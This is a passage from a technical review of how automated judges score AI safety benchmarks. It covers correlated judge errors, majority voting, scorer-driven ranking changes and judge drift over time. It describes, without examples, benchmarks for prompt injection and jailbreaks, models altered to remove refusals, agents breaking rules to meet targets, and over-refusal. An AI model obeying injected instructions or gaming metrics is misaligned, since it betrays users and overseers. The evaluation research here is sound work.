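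*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted limits, restricts its corrected rates to between 0 and 1. That rule would change the negative harmful rate in the MLCommons figures to 0% and hide the evidence that something was wrong. However, *ScopeBench* presents its corrected figures only as a secondary check on the main result. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only if the calibration data cover the model in question, and otherwise reporting a range.

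### Estimating error rates without labels

Human labels are expensive, so some methods try to estimate judges' error rates from their verdicts alone. Statisticians call these latent-class methods because they treat the true label as a hidden (latent) category.

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating judges' accuracy without knowing the correct answers. A common version first treats the majority verdict on each output as provisionally correct. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, then recalculates the probability that each output is harmful, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the method with language-model judges to find verdicts that are likely to be wrong.

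Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an output. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of harmful outputs, three sensitivities and three specificities. The verdicts can therefore determine the error rates if the judges do better than chance and make independent errors.

Two judges supply only three independent numbers, which is too few for the five unknowns. Hui and Walter's method solves this by using two populations with different rates of the condition. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, because each population has its own rate but the tests' error rates are supposed to be the same in both. Veterinary researchers often use this approach, for example in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*. If $\theta_i$ is the rate in population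 $i$, the probability that both tests are positive is

$$P(+,+) = Se_1 Se_2 \theta_i + (1 - Sp_1)(1 - Sp_2)(1 - \theta_i)$$

A safety tester could use plain requests as one population and attacks as the other, since attacks usually produce more harm. But the judges' error rates would probably differ between the two. Schwinn and colleagues found that accuracy varied considerably even from one attack to another.

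Both methods in their basic form also assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one judge's verdict gives no further information about another's. The formula multiplies $Se_1$ by $Se_2$, which is valid only under this assumption.

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that judges err independently given the true label. Shared errors violate this assumption, and the violation may not be detectable from the verdicts. Suppose 60 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. Three judges flag all 60, and all three also flag the same 40 refusals because those refusals mention weapons. The data then contain 100 unanimous flags and 900 unanimous passes, just as they would if three perfect judges had reviewed a set with 100 harmful outputs. The method would estimate a harmful rate of about 10% and error rates near zero for the judges. If the judges had instead all missed the same 30 harmful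 outputs and made no other mistakes, it would estimate a harmful rate of 3%.

Medical researchers have studied shared errors among diagnostic tests for decades. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) explains that tests can share errors because they use the same mechanism, or because severe cases are easier for every test to detect. Both reasons plausibly apply to safety judges, because many are language models and blatant harm is easier to recognise than subtle harm.

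The resulting bias can be large. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which had correlated results among people with the disease. A model that assumed independence overstated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was.

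Standard checks did not reliably find the problem. One common check compares the observed correlations between tests with those the model predicts. It identified the correct pair only 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 65% of the time.

Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors, which worked well in their simulations. However, one of their five simulated tests was independent of the others, and safety testers may have no judge that is independent of the rest. Allowing for more kinds of dependence also adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then no longer determine a unique answer. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* similarly concludes that if language models' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts can at best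 place bounds on the true rate. A sample of human labels can narrow those bounds, provided the people don't make the same mistakes as the judges.

### Majority voting

Many researchers use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict, which works very well if the judges' errors are independent. Three judges with Judge A's error rates would then have a combined sensitivity of 0.97 and specificity of 0.99, and would report a harmful rate of 6.5% when the true rate was 6%. If all three made exactly the same errors, the panel would report 10.1%, the same as a single judge.

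Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

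$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. Using models from different companies helped little, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

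The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority verdict was wrong on 37% of the items on which the judges disagreed. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%, although a tester would need reference labels to know which member was best. The Dawid-Skene method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority on the first dataset and only slightly more accurate on another.

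Some shared errors could come from ambiguous items, on which people also disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

The effective number of votes could be higher or lower for a panel of safety judges, since comparing sentences is a different task. Kohli found a similar value, 2.0, on RewardBench, which includes some safety items. In Schwinn and colleagues' experiment, the average of the four judges' scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings either.

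Voting can still reduce errors that judges don't share, such as the opposing biases in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's panel. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an error shared by every judge shifts the panel's average without causing disagreement. A tester who sends only disputed outputs to human reviewers will miss these errors. Finding them requires people to also label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, including passes.

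## What the choice of judge does to benchmark scores and rankings

A safety benchmark consists of a set of requests and a method of scoring the responses. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model different scores because their requests differ, their scoring methods differ, or both. Readers can rarely tell which from published scores, because testers usually score each benchmark's responses only with that benchmark's own judge.

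Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two causes by splitting each of the five benchmarks whose rubrics they compared into a request set and a scorer, meaning the judging model together with its rubric, scale and cutoff. They ran all 25 combinations of request set and scorer on 13 open models. Four were ordinary models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, three were "abliterated" models, deliberately altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and six were popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance and medicine. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers judged the same answer, so randomness in the models' answers can't explain differences between scorers.

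### One request set, five scores

The table shows what happened to the responses to the ForbiddenQuestions requests.

| Scorer | Judging model | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flagged nearly everything, whichever requests the researchers paired it with, because its rubric counts almost any answer as harmful. Its scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they ranked the models.

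The scorers in the middle three rows all run on GPT-4o-mini and judged identical responses, yet their unsafe rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.45. Since the model was the same, the gap must come mainly from the rubrics and scales.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed a benchmark's scorer but kept its request set fixed, and vice versa. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for changes of scorer and 0.099 for changes of request set. These figures almost certainly exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which would have made the first one much larger.

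The study gives only weak evidence that scorers matter more than requests, though its evidence that scorers matter a lot is much stronger. Scorers produced the larger variation for only 8 of the 13 models. If scorers and requests mattered equally, a split at least that favourable to scorers would occur about 29% of the time. A test that also counts the size of each difference gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive. A different set of five benchmarks might well give a different answer.

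The unsafe rate from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across request sets (a standard deviation of 0.056), and the rate from StrongREJECT's varied most (0.142). Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute JailbreakBench's stability to its strict requirement for specific harmful details. That is plausible, but JailbreakBench also flags few responses, and a rate near zero cannot vary much.

The choice of requests also affected how much the scorers differed. The standard deviation across scorers was about 0.11 for the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench requests, and 0.20 for HarmEval's. HarmEval filtered its requests with a toxicity classifier, which favours offensive wording, while StrongREJECT looked for requests with specific, checkable answers. Benchmark developers can therefore make scores less dependent on the judge by writing requests for which a harmful answer is easy to recognise.

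### Stable ends and an unstable middle

Rankings ignore differences in overall severity, so they should be more robust than scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models from least safe (1st) to safest (13th) under each of the remaining combinations. Gemma 2 was always between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models were always between 1st and 4th.

The middle of the ranking was much less stable. Seven models had average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, and the standard deviations of their ranks ran from 1.3 to 2.6, compared with at most 0.78 for the six most stable models. The finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine positions, and the medical model Meditron3 moved across six. The three least stable models were all fine-tuned for a specialist field.

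Part of this pattern would appear in any ranking, because a model at either end can move in only one direction, while a model in the middle can move in both. The movements also reflect changes in both the request set and the scorer. Still, most of the stable comparisons were ones that hardly need a benchmark, such as Gemma 2 against a model altered to stop it refusing. A developer choosing between two ordinary fine-tuned models would usually be comparing models in the unstable part of the ranking.

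### Fraud and privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether the benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm, using a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. If "privacy" means the same thing on every benchmark, a ranking of models by their privacy scores on one benchmark should resemble the privacy ranking on another. It should also resemble that ranking more than it resembles, say, the fraud ranking on its own benchmark, which has the same scorer but covers a different harm.

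They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the rankings were. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows six of their ten categories.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
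| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud passes the test by only 0.03, a tiny margin with 13 models. Privacy fails, and only four of the ten categories pass. The fraud ranking also looks much like the rankings for other harms on the same benchmark, so much of the agreement about fraud may come from models' general willingness to comply with harmful requests rather than anything specific to fraud.

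The large difference between fraud and privacy in the first column is harder to dismiss. A developer who quotes a model's fraud ranking from one benchmark could expect roughly the same ranking from another, but it would be unwise to expect this for privacy.

The requests that most divided the scorers suggest why. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation of this, while others penalise only answers that give usable steps. Other requests asked how a person might react to someone collecting their travel history without consent, and the scorers differed on whether a thoughtful discussion counts as harmful engagement. The judges may not be the only cause, though. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the "privacy" category may cover different things in different benchmarks.

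### When a judge is stricter with some models

A change of judge can alter a ranking only if it affects some models' scores more than others. Suppose models A and B score $a$ and $b$ with one judge, and switching to another judge changes their scores by $d_A$ and $d_B$. The new gap between them is

$$(a + d_A) - (b + d_B) = (a - b) + (d_A - d_B)$$

The models swap places only if $d_A - d_B$ is larger than the original gap and points the other way.

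Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how uneven such changes are for two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and the small trained version of StrongREJECT. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models, using 300 HarmBench requests, and had both judges assess about 5.27 million responses. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower attack success rates, as expected from its stricter definition, but the gap between the judges varied widely. The paper reports discrepancies of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. The gap differed clearly even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

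The study's design probably increases these figures. Beyer and colleagues judged every intermediate attempt in each attack and counted a request as a success if any attempt succeeded, so false flags accumulate. They had no human labels for these responses. The two judges apply different criteria, so they may disagree without either being wrong, though Beyer and colleagues argue that at least one must be.

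The same paper also has a smaller example with human labels. An automated judge found that OpenAI's o1 responded safely to about 87.5% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 78.9%. With human labels, the scores were 92% and 90%, so o1's lead shrank from 8.6 points to 2.

o1's lead was highly significant with the automated judge (p ≈ 0.004) and not significant with the human labels (p ≈ 0.38). These p-values are rough because Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated scores by measuring a published chart, and their test treats the two models' results as independent even though both models received the same requests. The fall in o1's lead doesn't depend on the test. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, changing the judge affected Llama-2's and Llama-3's scores unevenly enough to reverse their ranking.

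### Agreement between whole benchmarks

Researchers have also compared complete benchmarks, each with its own requests and scoring. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, AI systems that can use tools and take actions. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

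Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. If $m$ benchmarks rank $n$ models without ties, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, then

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Kendall's W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total rank. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models with complete results, and concluded that the rankings agreed no more than random ones would.

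Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so 0.10 is lower than chance would typically produce. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, though with so few models, that could easily happen by chance. The table shows the unsafe rates for five of the 12 models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
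| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

InjecAgent barely separates the models, which weakens the conclusion. Of the 11 models in the calculation, 10 scored 0% and Grok failed one case out of 50. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a high rate (42%), was excluded because it had no AgentHarm result. The W of 0.10 is therefore close to a comparison of only three benchmarks.

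The AgentDojo results are also strange, because three of the most capable models fell for essentially every attack on it but resisted every attack on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues explain that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but such agents should have followed InjecAgent's too. A scoring error that reversed safe and unsafe would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus its "security" score, which is correct only if a higher score means that fewer attacks succeeded. The published figures don't show whether it does. If the score runs the other way, AgentDojo's correlation with ODCV-Bench would be +0.53 instead of −0.53, and the benchmarks would agree considerably more.

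#### How many models a comparison needs

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. It compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of agents' actions and decide whether they are unsafe. Across seven models, the correlation between safety on AgentHarm and the share of safe records that a model correctly passed on R-Judge was −0.64. This suggested that models that refuse harmful tasks also raise more false alarms, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

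Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The result for all 18 models is also uncertain, because it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' 11 models and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13. These studies can show that particular models change rank, but they give only a rough estimate of how strongly two benchmarks are related.

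In the largest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose results depended heavily on output formatting, leaving 48 for analysis. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The main patterns held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

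#### How much a single safety score can tell

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines whether a model's average across several benchmarks reliably summarises its safety. The study covers 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts.

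The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, against 1.5% for the choice of model and 0.5% for the scaffold. The benchmark figure would be large even if every benchmark ranked the models identically, provided that some benchmarks were harder than others. Rankings change between benchmarks when some models do unusually well or badly on particular ones. This interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the consistent differences between models.

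Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient, G, which estimates how much of the variation in models' average scores comes from differences between models that would persist on other benchmarks and scaffolds. G was 0.25, but with only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. An earlier summary on Gringras's website gave G as 0.000 and said that rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. The revised paper, which excludes faulty records such as 2,000 responses from the wrong Gemini model, supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody should base a release decision on this average, because the data can't show whether it is reliable.

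### Different subjects or poor measurement

A low correlation between two benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that either is flawed. A model can refuse to help its user commit fraud and still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email, so scores on AgentHarm and AgentDojo, which test these two behaviors, need not correlate. Refusal benchmarks should often disagree with over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether models reject harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two, because cautious models do well on the first and badly on the second. They also warn that a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so good benchmarks for it may correlate weakly.

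It is more reasonable to expect two benchmarks to agree when they target the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT requests disguised by three jailbreak templates, since both measure compliance with harmful requests. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, with an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. The two tests probably measure something in common, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of safety.

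Other results point to faults in the measurement itself. R-Judge's main metric is an F1 score, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch every unsafe record and be right on 52.7% of its flags. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe records, its F1 score would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.69$$

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, even though they could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The constant answer would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy.

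AgentHarm has a different weakness, because its main score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent that tries and fails therefore gets some of the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on a test of scientific knowledge, had the best AgentHarm safety score. Wang and colleagues' main score doesn't distinguish whether the model was unwilling to do the harmful tasks or unable to complete them.

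A benchmark may also measure something other than what its name suggests. In one question from BBQ, a common test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A better judge would not fix this problem, because BBQ is a multiple-choice test.

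The scoring method can also make benchmarks look alike. Desai and colleagues tested what predicted a high correlation between pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Using a language model as the judge in both benchmarks was a strong predictor, but sharing a subject was not. One explanation is that the judges' scoring tendencies influence the rankings. Another is that judged benchmarks require free-text answers, which may draw on different abilities from multiple-choice questions. But free-text benchmarks with a fixed correct answer did not separate clearly from multiple-choice ones, which makes the judge a more likely cause.

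Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions, the models' average score rose from 33.7% with answer options to 53.3% without them. GPT-5.2 ranked first in one version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the 20-point gap combines a change in question format with a change in scoring method.

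Ordinary programming mistakes can change scores just as much. In a side experiment on factual questions, Gringras's scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of a chosen answer, which inflated the gap between two scaffolds from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the error by reading individual responses next to their scores, after a planned check of alternative statistical analyses had missed it.

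### Comparisons that survive a change of judge

Scores on some benchmarks barely change with a different judge. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether AI models that control robots and similar machines recognise physical risks and respond to them well. It scored the responses of five models with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same reference answers and scoring criteria for each judge. Replacing GPT-5 with either of the other judges changed no model's score by more than 1.5 points. Claude produced the same rankings as GPT-5 on both parts of the benchmark. Gemini changed the order of three models on one part, but their GPT-5 scores were within 1.9 points of each other.

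If no score can move by more than 1.5 points, two models more than 3 points apart can't swap places. The fixed reference answers probably explain much of this stability, because they leave the judge less to decide. But the Gemini judge's largest change on each part was to raise another Gemini model's score by 1.5 points, which could be chance but would matter when models have close scores.

Zhang's rewording experiment shows that large changes in scores can also leave a ranking unchanged. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under every prompt, although their average rates were only about 10 points apart and each model's rate moved by more than 18 points across prompts. The prompts that raised one model's rate also raised the other's, so $d_A$ and $d_B$ in the equation above were both large but differed little.

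A model's place can be uncertain even at the end of a ranking. Zhang describes MiniMax M2 as reliably the safest of the six models, but its average rate was only about 3 points below GPT-4.1's, and in 51.5% of the resampled datasets some prompts reversed the order of the two. When Zhang divided the prompts among three judging models, the average Kendall's tau between rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74. At 0.74, two configurations disagree on the order of roughly two of the 15 pairs of models on average. Differences between the prompts may account for part of the drop.

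A comparison between models is most likely to hold under a different judge when their scores are far apart, the requests concern concrete harms, and the responses are similar in style. The gap needed varies by benchmark. Three points is enough on *EmbodiSafety*, while Beyer and colleagues' results suggest that 20 points may not be enough when attackers get many tries and the two judges define success differently. Comparisons between an ordinary model and one with an unusual defence are particularly risky, because the defence may change the style of the responses in a way that affects one judge more than another.

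A researcher can test whether a comparison depends on the judge by running a second judge on the saved responses, which takes little compute compared with the attacks. Beyer and colleagues recommend doing this and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. A hand check of that size would reveal a gross failure of the judge but would often miss a bias of 5 percentage points, because an error rate estimated from 100 responses can be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

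## How judges change over time

Developers update their judges and retire old versions, so a tester's judge can change without the tester choosing a new one. This can make trends misleading. Suppose a developer runs the same benchmark on each year's release of a chatbot, and the reported harmful rate falls from 8% to 5%. The chatbot may have become safer, but the chart would look the same if the judge had changed or someone had narrowed the criterion.

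A tester who saved last year's outputs can run the new judge on them to see how much the judge contributed. In this invented example, both judges are still available:

| | Last year's outputs | This year's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's judge | 8% | 7% |
| This year's judge | 6% | 5% |

The new judge accounts for two points of the fall and the new chatbot for one. If the judge is a prompted language model, the tester can also change the written criterion while keeping the model fixed. This is rarely possible with a trained classifier, because its criterion is mostly built into its weights.

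*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of hate speech written by language models. People had labelled the original outputs, but GPT-5-mini labelled most of the new ones. For OPT, an old open model, the number of outputs labelled hateful rose from 310 to 742 out of 1,836. Both studies used the same version of OPT, so the new labels are a likely cause. When GPT-5-mini relabelled the original study's outputs, its labels differed from the human ones for 29% of those from OPT, and across all the models its most common error was to label harmless text hateful.

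In the same replication, GPT-4's hateful outputs fell from 312 to zero, apparently because the study's two jailbreak prompts no longer worked on it. The drop is hard to attribute to the labels, because a judge that flags more outputs than people do would have raised the count.

### Perspective API

The best-documented case of judge drift is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) lists 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in another 29.

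Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Users could not choose a version, so a researcher who scored the same text twice, a few months apart, could not be sure of getting the same model both times.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how Perspective's toxicity scores changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a language model will continue a sentence offensively. The dataset's creators had scored the prompts before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts moved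 from non-toxic to toxic.

The dataset's creators used Perspective's scores to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, which probably exaggerates the fall. The texts that one version scores highly include its false alarms, so almost any other version would give those texts lower scores on average. In the top quarter of the scale, the number of sentences fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

But scores also fell for texts that nobody had selected in this way. Results for UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had appeared only a few months before the rescoring. In those results, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt averaged 33.2%. With the newer version of Perspective, the average for the same continuations was 23.6%.

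The newer scores may well be more accurate. Early versions of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and a model that never learned new slurs would gradually get worse. However, even if an update improves the scores, they cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

Retraining also distorted a leaderboard. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models by the share of their continuations that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM kept each model's original result, so its table mixed scores from different versions of the judge. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places with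 an unchanged share of 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

Researchers could also mix versions within a single test. They usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and most studies scored new continuations with the newer version but kept the prompts' 2020 labels. The "toxic" group therefore included thousands of prompts that the newer version would have scored as mild. Milder prompts tend to lead to milder continuations, so language models looked less toxic than they would have if one version had scored everything.

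Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that, researchers won't be able to use Perspective to rescore old outputs or to score a new language model's outputs on the same scale.

Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts. Users have to retrieve the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Developers of a replacement can compare its scores with those in the archive, but they can't use the archive to find out how earlier versions of Perspective would have scored the texts.

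### Successive versions of safety classifiers

Developers can download Meta's Llama Guard and keep using the same copy, which protects them from silent retraining, but moving to a newer version can change the verdicts a lot. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran the first three versions on 669,280 requests for misinformation in many languages. The first two typically flagged under 10% of the requests in a language, while Llama Guard 3 often flagged more than 30%. Where the rate rose from under 10% to over 30%, at least a fifth of the verdicts for that language changed. The change may be smaller when Llama Guard judges a language model's responses instead of the requests sent to it.

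*ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on another safety classifier, reports that Llama Guard 2 uses a longer list of hazards and that Llama Guard 3 covers more languages, such as French, Hindi and Thai. Llama Guard 3 still flagged under 10% of the requests in Igbo, which is not among the added languages that *ExpGuard* lists. Better language coverage may explain part of the increase, but a different criterion or greater strictness could also contribute.

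A newer classifier is not necessarily more accurate. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 score than Llama Guard 3 on five of six text benchmarks, with an average of 75.8 against 78.1. Llama Guard 4 was also trained on images and builds on a different base model, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), so Meta may have given up some accuracy on text to cover images.

Becker and colleagues found that OpenAI's current moderation model, omni-moderation, was slightly more robust than its predecessor, text-moderation, against hate speech altered to evade detection.

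None of these figures measures how many verdicts changed on the same responses. Two versions can have identical F1 scores and still disagree about many responses if the later version makes new mistakes that offset the ones it corrected.

### Changes behind the same name

A hosted judge can change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two types of change. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can change a judge's verdicts even if the tester's code stays the same.

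Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI could change which moderation model the name "omni-moderation-latest" refers to. However, a model whose name ends in "latest" doesn't always change often. In 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues ran OpenAI's older moderation model on texts that other researchers had scored in July 2024, and the results matched (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025).

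A model version identified by date should be less likely to change, but one paper reports that such a judge did. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. A measure of the judge's influence on the agents averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in each of eight identical runs in June. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the connection or in the code that reads the judge's answers could also produce eight results of exactly zero, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model.

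### Three ways a new version can differ

In the most careful studies of version changes, the judges assessed research proposals, papers, student essays or the quality of chatbot answers, not safety. These studies show what can happen when a new model replaces an old judge, but not how often it happens to safety judges or how large the effect is.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on 348 machine learning research proposals. They treat a judge's score for proposal $x$ as

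$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ determine how much each quality counts, the offset $b_v$ raises or lowers the result for every proposal, and the function $g_v$ converts that result into a score. For a safety judge, the qualities might be how specific an answer is and how serious the potential harm is.

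Each part can change when a new version $v$ replaces the old one. A change in $b_v$ shifts the scale, making the judge stricter or more lenient without changing how it ranks items. A change in $w_v$ changes the ranking. If $g_v$ becomes too flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same score.

The table shows results for the three open models and two hosted pairs that Zhang and Yang tested later. The first results column covers 48 proposals, including 12 known to be flawed and 12 known to be sound. The last column shows how well each version separated the flawed proposals from the sound ones. All figures are in standard deviations.

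| Change of judge | Shift on the 48 proposals | Shift on a larger pool | Separation of sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 to 3.11 |
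| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | not tested | 1.78 to 2.12 |

#### Moved origin

Qwen is the clearest example of a judge whose whole scale shifted. The new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike, so a higher cutoff would correct much of the difference, but not all of it. The new version replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, whereas rerunning the same version would have replaced about 25%.

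#### Changed order

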